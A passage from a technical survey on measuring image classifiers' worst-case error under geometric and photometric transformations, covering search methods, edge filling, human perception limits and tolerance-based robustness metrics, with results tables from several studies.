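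$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\,\hat e(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat e(\theta)\big],$$

where $\hat e(\theta)$ is the share of sampled images that the classifier mislabels under transformation $\theta$.

Suppose that each of 775 transformations has a true error of 40%. On 100 images, each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. If the estimates were independent, the highest would typically be around 55%. With 1,000 images, it would be around 45%. Neighbouring rotations tend to fool a classifier on the same images, so the highest estimate overstates the true error by less than this, but the overstatement still grows as the tester tries more transformations.

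The remedy is to choose the worst transformation on one sample of images and score it on another. The second score is an unbiased estimate of that transformation's error, so on average it is a lower bound on the true set-level worst case, like the result of any other search.

Volpi and Murino searched for the most damaging sequence of changes and measured its effect on the same images. In one experiment they tried 10,000 random sequences on 1,000 MNIST digits, and the lowest accuracy averaged 16%, compared with 99% on the unmodified digits. Luck could explain at most a few points of that fall, so their conclusion stands, but a fall of 5 points from the same procedure would be very weak evidence of vulnerability.

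Measuring worst-case error itself doesn't require a second sample. The search checks the classifier's actual answers on each image, and a wrong answer is a failure however the tester found it. Classifiers that vote over random copies are an exception, since their answers can vary between runs.

### A one-pixel shift made in different ways

All of this assumes that the transformation itself is well defined. "Shift the picture by one pixel" sounds precise enough, but the software has to decide what to put at the edge, and often how to resize the picture as well. Azulay and Weiss, in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, first released in 2018 and revised in 2019, measured how much this matters. They took 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and made a one-pixel change in four ways:

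- Cut a random square out of the picture, enlarge or shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels, and compare it with a second square cut one pixel further along the diagonal.
- Shrink the picture until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, and move it by one pixel.
- Do the same, but fill the background with a weighted average of nearby picture pixels.
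- Leave the small picture in place on its black background and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

They then counted how often the network's label changed. The table gives the results for the first two methods. PyTorch and Keras are software packages that supply ready-trained networks.

| Network | Package | Square moved | Small picture moved on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PyTorch | 6% | 18% |
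| VGG-16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 7% | 19% |

With 1,000 pictures, sampling error is at most about 3 points, too small to explain the gap between the columns. The two versions of ResNet-50 also differ by far more than sampling error, although they have the same name and design. If a report specifies only "ResNet-50, one-pixel shift", the figure could be anywhere from 6% to 29%.

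These figures measure how often the predicted label changed when each picture got a single shift that did not depend on the network. They are not worst-case errors, because a search over all one-pixel shifts would find at least as many label changes.

The second column may reflect unfamiliar framing as much as sensitivity to shifts, because the networks never saw shrunken pictures on black backgrounds in training. Azulay and Weiss raise this objection, and their further tests support it. When they enlarged the embedded picture to nearly fill the frame, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer designs when the picture was around 100 pixels across.

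Moving the square also changed the label less often when the framing was familiar. Azulay and Weiss scored each picture by its similarity to the ten most similar training pictures. The label almost never changed for pictures with close matches, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical pictures. The choice of test pictures can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

In the first method, how far the network's input shifts also depends on the square's size, because the square moves before the software resizes it. A one-pixel move of a 448-pixel square becomes a half-pixel move in the 224-pixel picture that the network receives. In the second method, the picture always moves by one full pixel of the network's input.

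### What fills the edges

Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame and leaves gaps elsewhere that have to be filled. A network might then misclassify the image because useful content is missing or because the filled areas look strange.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the first explanation by surrounding each picture with a wide black border before transforming it, so that nothing could leave the frame, and training new networks on the bordered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy on the grid was 6.6% with the border and 2.8% without it. On ImageNet, it was 15.4% with the border and 31.4% without it. Lost content therefore can't be the main cause of the errors, because most of them remain on CIFAR-10 when nothing is lost, and on ImageNet they increase.

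The CIFAR-10 grid was run twice to study the effect of how the gaps left by a transformation are filled. One run left the gaps black, and the other filled them with a mirror image of the nearby part of the picture. The table gives the accuracy for each run under the worst transformation on the grid.

| Training | Black filling | Mirrored filling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| On adversarial noise | 7.2% | 12.9% |
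| On random rotations and shifts, black filling | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| On random rotations and shifts, mirrored filling | 41.5% | 54.0% |
| On random rotations and shifts, both fillings | 57.0% | 52.6% |

Changing the filling changes which of the first two networks appears more robust. The third and fourth lose 12 to 19 points when the filling doesn't match their training. These two networks had partly learned to handle one kind of edge, so a test that used only that kind would have overstated their resistance to rotation.

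A third option is to wrap the image around, so that a column of pixels leaving on the right comes back on the left. This is convenient for theory because no pixels are lost or added. Some networks, such as AFC, provably give the same answer under whole-pixel shifts of this kind. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC with more realistic shifts.

A guarantee for wrap-around shifts doesn't carry over to the shifts that a camera produces. AFC keeps its label under every whole-pixel wrap-around shift, but a camera that turns slightly loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. Shifman and Weiss imitated this by resizing each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cutting out a square of 224 pixels and moving the square. AFC kept its label under every allowed move on 97.3% of the pictures when the square could move by up to one pixel, and on 87.7% when it could move by up to nine.

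Moving the square is the most realistic of these methods, but it needs spare picture around the edge. A 224-pixel square in the middle of a 256-pixel picture has only 16 pixels to spare on each side. Rotation uses up this room quickly, because a square of side $s$ rotated by $\theta$ fits inside an upright square only if that square has a side of at least

$$s\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta).$$

For $s = 224$ and $\theta = 30°$, the source image must be at least 306 pixels on each side. A 256-pixel image has enough real content to fill the corners for rotations of up to about 9 degrees. For larger rotations, the tester has to fill the corners with something else or start from a larger image.

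### Blending and blur

Rotations and fractional shifts also blend neighbouring pixels, which can remove detail. In the extreme case of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, a half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation averages every black pixel with a white one and turns the pattern plain grey. A classifier's failure to detect stripes in the grey image is not evidence that it is vulnerable to shifts, because the interpolation has removed the stripes.

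Photographs lose less, but a classifier that depends on fine texture may still react to the blur. A tester can check by rotating the picture by 5 degrees and then back. Everything except the corners returns to its place, but the picture has been blended twice. If the classifier labelled the original correctly and mislabels this version, blur alone may be enough to cause the error.

Rounding to the nearest pixel avoids the blur caused by blending neighboring pixels, but it leaves jagged edges. Rotating a large photograph before shrinking it usually preserves more detail than shrinking it first, because the blending then affects much smaller features.

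Certificates must also cover these blending effects. Li and colleagues can reuse their limit for rotation when the image's brightness changes as well as its rotation.

### How wide may a "small" range be?

Widening the range of allowed transformations can't lower the worst-case error and may raise it, so a tester could make almost any classifier look bad by choosing a wide enough range. The range therefore needs a justification independent of the result. For example, a tester could allow only changes that people don't notice, or also allow noticeable changes as long as people still recognise the picture.

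*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) measured how large a transformation must be for people to notice it. Observers saw an ImageNet photograph beside a transformed copy and had to pick out the copy. Guessing would be right half the time, so the team set the threshold at 75% correct. Observers reached it at a rotation of 3.6 degrees, an enlargement of 3%, and a shift of 0.23 degrees of visual angle, which is the angle the shift spans at the viewer's eye. The equivalent shift in pixels depends on viewing distance. If a picture 224 pixels wide spans 10 degrees of the viewer's vision, 0.23 degrees is about 5 pixels.

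By that standard, a range of 3 degrees is roughly invisible, while the 30-degree range used by Engstrom and colleagues is plainly visible. But a visible rotation doesn't usually change what a picture shows, so this standard is stricter than a test of classification requires.

People can recognize objects after much larger changes. Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation Make...*, showed people computer-generated pictures for a fortieth of a second each, followed by a noise pattern to cut short further processing, and asked whether each showed a car, a ship, a motorcycle or an animal. At the highest of four levels of variation, objects could turn by up to 90 degrees either way within the picture and vary by up to 60% in size and position. On plain backgrounds, people were right about 95% of the time at every level,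 as long as the objects did not also rotate in depth, which shows a different side of them.

People handled changes in position most easily, followed by rotation within the picture and then changes in size. Photographic backgrounds made large changes harder. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* also reports high accuracy after 25 milliseconds of viewing, in an experiment with five categories and seven levels of variation.

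These results suggest that most objects remain recognisable after a 30-degree rotation, but they don't show that the rotation preserves all thousand ImageNet labels, because telling a car from a ship is much easier than telling one breed of terrier from another. The objects also stayed inside the frame, whereas a shift in a worst-case test can cut them off.

The evidence is broader for photometric changes. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected about 70,000 answers from 7,718 people, who chose among 16 categories for altered pictures. The 14 kinds of alteration included brightness, hue and saturation. As in the earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues, the team measured each alteration by how much visible information it removed. People's accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly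 after a turning point, which is a natural place to end a range.

Shen and colleagues also found that testing only a few preset strengths can leave much of a range untested. The five brightness settings in ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of altered pictures, reached only 59% of the scale from no visible change to complete loss. For one kind of noise, the preset strengths left out almost all the milder half of the scale, and the ranking of two networks reversed when the team tested the full scale. Their scale can't measure geometric changes, so it can't be used to set a limit on rotation.

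Even with human data, the limit depends heavily on whether the tester wants people's labels to stay correct or to stay the same. For contrast changes to ImageNet pictures, Hu and colleagues found a limit of 0.77 based on people's accuracy, but people's answers became noticeably less consistent with those for the original pictures once a change had removed only 0.28 of the visible information.

These experiments showed people random changes, whereas a worst-case test shows the classifier the most damaging change that a search can find for each picture. If people fail on 5% of random rotations, they could fail on a much larger share of pictures when each is shown at its most damaging rotation.

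A direct check is to show people the transformed pictures that fooled the classifier. Suppose 690 of 1,000 pictures fail, and people mislabel 20 out of a random 200 of the fooling versions. About 69 of the failures may then be due to the transformation rather than the classifier, and no longer counting them as failures lowers the error from 69% to about 62%. The corrected error may be too low, because another transformation in the range might fool the classifier on some of those 69 pictures and still leave them recognisable. The tester should also show people the originals, since some are hard to label even before they are transformed.

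### What another team needs to repeat the test

To reproduce a worst-case figure, another team needs to know:

- **The classifier:** the exact trained version and where it came from, since the name of the design isn't enough.
- **The images:** which ones, how many, how the tester selected them, and whether the count includes those that the classifier mislabels when unmodified.
- **The preparation:** the picture size, and the order in which the software resizes, cuts and transforms.
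- **The transformation:** the formula and limits, the filling, the interpolation and, for photometric changes, the pixel scale and any clipping.
- **The search:** every grid point, or the number of random draws and the seed that generates them, or the step size, number of steps and starting points of a gradient search.
- **The score:** whether a failure means a wrong label or a changed one, whether each image gets its own worst transformation, and the interval.

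Small omissions in describing the transformations can matter. Engstrom and colleagues describe their shifts as roughly 10% of the picture's size, but 3 pixels out of 28 on MNIST is 10.7%, while 24 out of 299 on ImageNet is 8%. The order of rotation and shift also matters. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees and then shifting it 24 pixels to the right moves its centre 24 pixels to the right. Shifting it first moves the centre about 21 pixels to the right and 12 pixels up or down, depending on the direction of rotation.

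Even a careful description of the set-up may omit something that changes the result. Engstrom and colleagues report that the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the grid is 2.8% in their main results but 8.1% in their comparison of fillings, although both use black filling and nominally the same set-up. The gap is about ten times what sampling error on 10,000 images could explain, so something else must have differed, perhaps the trained network or a detail of the search.

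Publishing the code and trained network helps settle such questions. Publishing the transformation that fooled the network on each failed image helps more, because another team can then confirm 690 failures with 690 predictions instead of repeating a search that may take 775,000.

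## How does worst-case error differ from clean test error?

Clean error measures mistakes on only one version of each image. If the classifier gets that version right, clean error doesn't show whether a rotation of half a degree would cause a mistake or whether it would take fifty degrees. Worst-case error is clean error plus added error, the share of images that the classifier gets right unmodified but wrong under some allowed transformation. A classifier that mislabels 5% of unmodified images could therefore have a worst-case error anywhere from 5% to 100%.

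The photographs in a test set show dogs at different sizes and angles, but most of them, like most training photographs, have the subject upright and near the middle. A network can therefore do well on the test set even if it misclassifies tilted images.

### The same networks under three tests

In work revised in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks in several ways and measured each one's accuracy on unmodified pictures, under random rotations and shifts, and under the worst point of their 775-point grid. The training methods were:

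- **Standard training**, which for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes cutting out a random part of each picture (cropping).
- **Noise training**, on pictures with adversarial noise.
- **Random augmentation**, which rotates and shifts each training picture at random within the range of the test.
- **Worst-of-ten training**, which draws ten random transformations of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss.

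| Pictures | Training | Clean accuracy | Random accuracy | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Standard without cropping | 70.81% | 59.09% | 16.52% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
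| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | Noise | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |

On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 10 points but raised random accuracy by 5 and grid accuracy by 1.5, so whether it improved the network depends on which measure matters to the user. Worst-of-ten training raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points over standard training, but it raised grid accuracy by 21 points. Someone who compared only clean accuracy would have no reason to prefer it, especially as it took about six times as long to train.

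Training on the hardest of ten transformations works better than random augmentation, probably because the network already handles most random transformations, so training on them changes little. Picking the hardest concentrates the training on failures.

Changing how a network is used, without retraining it, can also lower clean accuracy while raising grid accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues classified each picture by a vote over the network's predictions on several randomly transformed copies. For the standard ImageNet network, this lowered clean accuracy from 76.0% to 73.2% and raised grid accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2%. For the standard MNIST network, it lowered both, with grid accuracy falling from 26.0% to 18.8%.

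The ImageNet result for worst-of-ten training shows that a network can gain worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts without losing clean accuracy. Training against pixel noise, however, usually lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that ImageNet networks trained to resist noise of up to 4 levels out of 255 had clean accuracies of 50% to 84%, compared with 93.6% for the reference network without such training. The gap was still substantial when the two networks had the same design.

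### Passing one robustness test and failing another

The noise-trained MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.65% but withstood the full grid on only 1.20% of digits. Separate tests by Engstrom and colleagues show that noise training badly reduced its resistance to shifts but left its resistance to rotation almost unchanged. Its accuracy was 34% on a grid of shifts alone, compared with 90% for the standard network, and 72% on a grid of rotations alone, compared with 71%.

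In the 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, noise training had little effect. An ImageNet network called Inception v3 was 28.2% accurate under the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling that their search found, and its noise-trained version was 30.6% accurate. The noise-trained version was also 1.4 points more accurate on clean pictures.

Training a network on a set of transformations can lower its accuracy on some of them. On ImageNet, random augmentation that included shifts lowered accuracy on the grid of shifts from 60.4% to 45.7%. Clean accuracy also fell by 10 points, which matches most of that drop. On the grid of rotations, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 47.2%.

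Design changes can also help with only some transformations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* tests averaging the network's features over the whole image, so that their position matters less. This greatly improved robustness to shifts but not to rotation or scaling. Under rotation, two versions that kept more of the spatial layout were more stable than one of the modified networks, possibly because discarding positions also loses information about orientation.

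When Engstrom and colleagues combined adversarial noise with rotations and shifts, the two reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. A classifier that handles either change alone may therefore fail when both occur together.

### Classifiers with similar clean error

In 2015, Fawzi and Frossard used Manitest to compare four classifiers on MNIST. Two were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that is not a neural network. The scattering classifier uses fixed filters, rather than learned ones as a neural network does, and their output is designed to change little when an image shifts or deforms. The last three columns give the mean distance at which a classifier's label changes, so higher is better.

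| Classifier | Clean error | Shifts | Scaling and rotation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Curved-boundary support vector machine | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Neural network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering classifier | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The neural network and the scattering classifier differ in clean error by one digit in a thousand, but the scattering classifier tolerates clearly larger shifts. The neural network is more robust to scaling and rotation, though by only 0.1. Across all four classifiers in the table, lower clean error tends to go with greater robustness, but there can be exceptions among classifiers with nearly equal clean error.

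Training can also change how classifiers rank on robustness. Fawzi and Frossard trained the curved-boundary support vector machine on extra digits that they had randomly shifted, scaled and rotated. Its robustness score for all three transformations rose by about half, passing that of the neural network, which was trained without extra digits. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network lowered clean error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but made the network much more robust.

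A later experiment shows more clearly that lower clean error does not always bring greater robustness. Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, scored MNIST networks by the average probability they assigned to the correct label under random affine transformations. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, cut one network's clean error from 1.26% to 0.88%, but its robustness score stayed at 0.90. Adding small random shifts to the training images as well raised clean error to 1.04% and the robustness score to 0.93.

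### How strongly are the two linked across many networks?

In the accuracies that Wang and colleagues published for eighteen ImageNet networks, clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy under the worst transformation found, and 0.74 with their estimated lower bounds on worst-case accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.

Clean error and worst-case error are linked partly by definition, because every clean error also counts as a worst-case error. But added error, which leaves out the clean errors, also tended to be lower in networks with higher clean accuracy (a correlation of −0.72).

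In a straight-line fit to the eighteen networks, worst-case accuracy rises by 2.4 points for each point of clean accuracy, but the line typically misses an individual network by about 7 points, and some by much more. ResNet-152 and PiT both had a clean accuracy of 79.4%, but the search reduced ResNet-152's accuracy to 53.8% and PiT's to 36.6%. A weaker search on ResNet-152 is unlikely to explain the difference, because the estimated lower bound on its worst-case accuracy was 46.2%, and PiT's worst-case accuracy can be no higher than the 36.6% the search found.

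A more recent study found a similar pattern for changes in image size. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, shrank the test images step by step for twenty ImageNet networks and recorded the smallest size at which each network kept a fixed share of its clean accuracy. This minimum size correlated with clean accuracy at −0.89 (95% interval −0.96 to −0.78). On the fitted line, it falls from 74% of full size for a network with 70% clean accuracy to 56% for one with 84%. Leaving out any single network or design family made little difference to the correlation.

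This is strong evidence of a link with a set-level measure, but not with worst-case error, because Kirupakaran shrank all pictures by the same amount at each step. Dividing by clean accuracy also changes which models score well, and a model that keeps a larger share of a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), one model kept 30% of its clean performance under a strong adversarial noise attack and another kept 18%, but the first had weaker clean performance on most of the datasets.

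For pixel noise, the relationship between clean accuracy and worst-case accuracy has varied from negative to almost perfect. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared eighteen ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) trained 6,466 small network designs on adversarial noise. On CIFAR-10, their clean accuracy and their accuracy under a strong multi-step attack had a rank correlation of 0.985. In an earlier benchmark of such designs by Jung and colleagues, which used ordinary training, the correlation was only 0.32 under the strong attack but 0.89 under a weaker, single-step attack on the same networks.

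Clean accuracy may correlate weakly with worst-case accuracy because a strong attack reduces nearly every ordinarily trained network to almost no accuracy, leaving little difference between networks. The same could happen with rotations and shifts if the range is wide enough. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, standard CIFAR-10 training left only 2.8% accuracy, and a comparison of many such networks might show almost no correlation between clean and worst-case accuracy. A correlation found with one transformation range, search method and type of training may not hold for another.

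Clean accuracy gives a fair first guess at which of two ImageNet networks will be more robust to geometric changes if their clean accuracies are far apart. It is a poor guide when they are close, as they usually are when someone is choosing between good models.

### Which figure should a tester report?

The main objection to worst-case error is that a single rare transformation can decide the result. If a classifier mislabels a picture only when it is rotated between 17.0 and 17.3 degrees, a test from −30 to 30 degrees counts that picture as a failure, although the classifier is correct on 99.5% of the range. Rice and colleagues argue that the worst case can overstate the risk from regions so small that they hardly matter. They also think that an average can hide small regions that are too large to ignore.

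Critics can also object that the range is arbitrary, since nothing in the classifier determines how wide it should be. Average-case error has the same problem, because it depends on both the range and how likely each angle is.

One reason to measure worst-case error is that a camera in use sees many versions of the same object. If 1% of the range causes a mistake, one random view has a 1% chance of hitting it, but 100 independent views have a 63% chance of producing at least one mistake. Successive video frames are not independent, which can raise or lower the risk. If a camera were mounted at 17.1 degrees, the classifier would get the picture in the example above wrong in every frame. On the other hand, a system that pools its answers from many different views can outvote an occasional mistake.

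An attacker who can choose the transformation can try several until one causes an error. Trying ten random transformations per image was enough to make Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network misclassify 80% of images. Kanbak and colleagues study the worst case because even a rare failure may be unacceptable in sensitive applications.

Averages can also hide failures when a tester applies the same change to every picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, uses 133 settings, each a kind of image change at a given strength. It reports the largest drop in accuracy from any one setting and the share of settings that reduce a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The second measure helps distinguish one bad setting from many.

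### Are the failures really rare?

The strength of the objection about rare transformations depends on how much of the range causes mistakes. We can bound that share using the worst-of-ten results from Engstrom and colleagues.

Consider a picture that the network mislabels on at most 1% of the range. Ten random draws catch it with a probability of at most $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If $S$ is the share of pictures that the network mislabels on more than 1% of the range, then the error that ten draws find is, on average, at most

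$$S + 0.096\,(1 - S).$$

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, ten draws found an error of 79.9%, so $S$, the share of pictures that fail on more than 1% of the range, must be at least 78%. On ImageNet, ten draws found an error of 52.2%, so $S$ must be at least 47%. The measured worst-case error was 97% on CIFAR-10 and 69% on ImageNet, so these pictures account for most of it for both networks.

The objection is stronger for the standard MNIST network. A digit that fails on more than 10% of the range has at least a 65% chance of failing in at least one of ten draws. Ten draws produced failures for only 26.7% of digits, so at most 41% of digits fail on more than 10% of the range. The grid produced failures for 74% of digits, so at least 33% of digits fail somewhere in the range but on no more than 10% of it.

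### Measures that tolerate a few failures

A tester can build this kind of tolerance into the measure. For each picture $x_i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that a transformation drawn at random from the range causes a mistake. The tester then counts a picture as a failure only if $p_i$ exceeds a tolerance $\rho$:

$$E_\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[p_i > \rho\big].$$

Average-case error is the mean of the $p_i$. As *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) explains for noise, worst-case error depends only on whether there is any failure. A picture with $p_i = 0.001$ therefore counts the same as one with $p_i = 0.9$. Setting $\rho = 0$ almost gives worst-case error, but over a continuous range it misses any mistake that occurs only at a single exact value, such as "no change".

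In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) use $1 - E_\rho$ as a measure of accuracy and train networks to do well on it. Their experiments use pixel noise, not rotations or shifts. The table lists three of their CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random noise | Pictures right under at least 99% of noise | Accuracy under an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
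| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On adversarial noise | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| To tolerate most noise | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The network trained to tolerate most noise is the best of the three when noise arises by chance, and it keeps nearly all the clean accuracy of standard training. Against an attacker, however, it scores only 0.71%. Allowing it to fail on 1% of the noise raises its score to 88.55%, so a tester can't use the measure that allows these failures to approximate the worst case.

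Robey and colleagues also prove, for a simple model, that a classifier can lose much less accuracy when a few failures are tolerated than when none are. Their model has two classes of points, each spread in a bell-shaped cloud, and moves each point by a random amount within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Only movement along the line between the two clouds can help turn one class into the other. In $d$ dimensions, the typical movement along any one line is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$, or about a twenty-eighth of $\varepsilon$ for an MNIST picture with 784 pixels. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the loss in accuracy therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. With zero tolerance, the loss doesn't vanish, because the classifier must withstand the full movement of $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction.

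This reasoning doesn't apply to a rotation combined with a shift, which has only three parameters. A random draw from three dimensions lands near the values that cause errors far more often than a draw from 784. Results for standard CIFAR-10 networks fit this pattern. Robey and colleagues found that random noise reduced accuracy by 3 points, while Engstrom and colleagues found that random rotations and shifts reduced it by 32 points. The sizes of the two ranges aren't comparable, so dimension may not fully explain the difference.

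Estimating $E_\rho$ takes many draws, even though the transformations have few parameters. With a tolerance of 1%, an image that the classifier gets wrong on 2% of the transformation range should fail. It still passes about 40% of the time if a tester draws 100 transformations and allows one error, but only about 1% of the time with 1,000 draws and ten errors allowed.

### Weighting by likelihood or by loss

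Fawzi and Frossard's 2016 method weights each transformation by its likelihood, so small changes count more than large ones. This avoids a sharp cutoff where a rotation of 9.9 degrees counts in full and one of 10.1 degrees is ignored. The score is an average, so it depends on the chosen distribution. A basic one-layer MNIST network scored 0.90 with mild transformations and 0.30 with severe ones.

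To estimate the score, they average over $M$ pictures and several random transformations of each. They prove that the estimate is within $t$ of the true score with probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

An estimate within 0.03 with 95% confidence requires about 2,050 images. They add that, when the probabilities are the same for every image, the number of images times the number of transformations only needs to reach 2,050. As stated, that can't be right, because 2,050 rotations of a single image provide almost no information about other images.

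A good average can still conceal clear failures. Their most robust network scored 0.96 on mild transformations, but relatively small changes made it read a 2 as a 7, an 8 or a 3. Fawzi and Frossard therefore pair the average with a search for failures that are also likely to occur. The search moves through the range at random, and at each step compares a nearby transformation with the current one by

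$$\text{likelihood of the transformation} \times \text{probability of a wrong label}.$$

The search multiplies each transformation's likelihood by its chance of producing a wrong label. If a nearby transformation has a higher product, the search moves there. If the product is half as high, the search moves with a probability of one half. For example, if the current transformation has a likelihood of 1 and a 10% chance of a wrong label, and a nearby one has a likelihood of 0.4 and a 50% chance, the products are 0.1 and 0.2, so the search moves. Over many steps it collects failures in proportion to how often they would occur, which is more useful for finding a network's practical weaknesses than a single extreme case.

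Rice and colleagues instead weight transformations by loss, using their scale that runs from the average at $q = 1$ to the worst case as $q$ grows. Plain random draws estimate the score badly when $q$ is large, because a few rare, large losses dominate the result. They therefore start with random draws and gradually favour transformations with a higher loss, weighting each by an extra factor of $\ell(\theta)^t$ as $t$ rises from 0 to $q$. The geometric mean of the losses sampled along the way estimates the score. For example, with four equally likely transformations and losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4.6, the most damaging one gets 25% of the draws at $t = 0$ and 94% at $t = 1$.

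The experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and applied rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling of up to 10%, small crops and mirroring. The last column gives the highest losses found during the search.

| Training | $q = 1$ | $q = 10$ | $q = 100$ | $q = 1{,}000$ | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.44 | 2.45 | 4.64 | 4.89 | 5.63 |
| On random transformations | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

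For the standard network at $q = 100$, the same number of plain random draws gave an estimate of only 3.69. Training on random transformations reduced the loss by more than half at every point on the scale. The network trained this way is therefore better in both the average and the worst case, whereas the ranking of the noise-resistant networks of Robey and colleagues depends on which case is measured.

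## How vulnerable are classifiers to changes of brightness, contrast and colour?

Brightness has so few distinct settings that a tester can try them all. Pei and colleagues did this in 2017 for six ImageNet networks and five commercial image-recognition services. They added between −100 and 100 levels to every pixel and counted the settings at which the label changed.

| System | Settings that changed the label, out of 200 |
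|---|---|
| Xception | 21.6 |
| MobileNet | 23.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 39.0 |
| VGG-16 | 39.4 |
| VGG-19 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0 |
| Clarifai | 25.4 |
| IBM | 44.0 |
| Amazon | 52.5 |
| Google | 81.9 |
| Microsoft | 100.5 |

Each figure is an average over only ten pictures, so the ranking means little. The figures count brightness settings rather than pictures, but they give a minimum for the number of pictures affected. ResNet-50 changed its label at 430 settings across the ten pictures. Each picture can contribute at most 200, so the label changed for at least three pictures. The same reasoning gives at least six for Microsoft's service.

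Many of the new labels were probably near misses. The number of violations fell significantly when Pei and colleagues also accepted the label the classifier had ranked second for the original picture.

On the example picture for MobileNet, the brightness settings that changed the label followed no obvious pattern. But on the example picture for blur, nearly every setting beyond a certain strength changed the label. If brightness generally lacks a pattern, testing only the ends of its range is as unreliable as it is for rotation.

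Trying every brightness setting found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient search. Worst-case error, however, counts a picture as a failure if even one setting changes its label. If 43 settings change a picture's label and the gradient search finds one of them, the ratio is 43, but both methods count the picture as a failure. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how many pictures the gradient search wrongly passed as safe, which is the number that matters for worst-case error.

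### One chain of changes for every picture

Volpi and Murino (2019) looked for the set-level worst case, applying the same transformation to every picture. They built these transformations from 211 elementary changes of colour, tone and sharpness.

| Change | Settings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness (multiplies pixel values) | 20 | 0.6 to 1.4, or 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Contrast | 20 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Colour strength | 20 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
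| Sharpness | 20 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Automatic contrast | 20 | cut-off of 0 to 0.3 |
| Solarising (inverts values above a threshold) | 20 | threshold of 0 to 20 |
| Conversion to grey | 1 | – |
| Adding to red, green or blue | 30 each | up to 120 levels either way, or up to 30 |

Where the table gives two ranges, the choice depended on the experiment. A chain of three changes, with repeats allowed, can take $211^3$ forms, or about 9.4 million. Volpi and Murino searched these chains in two ways. The first drew chains at random and kept the most damaging. The second was an evolutionary algorithm:

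1. Draw ten random chains and measure the network's accuracy under each.
2. Pick parents at random, favouring chains that leave low accuracy.
3. Cut two parents at the same point and swap their tails, which gives two new chains.
4. Replace each change in the new chains with a random one, with a probability of 10%.
5. Measure the new chains and repeat from step 2.

They ran both searches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and on a widely used face detector, which they scored by whether it found the face in each picture.

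| System | Changes per chain | Clean accuracy | Worst random chain | Worst evolved chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST networks | 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% | 12.2% |
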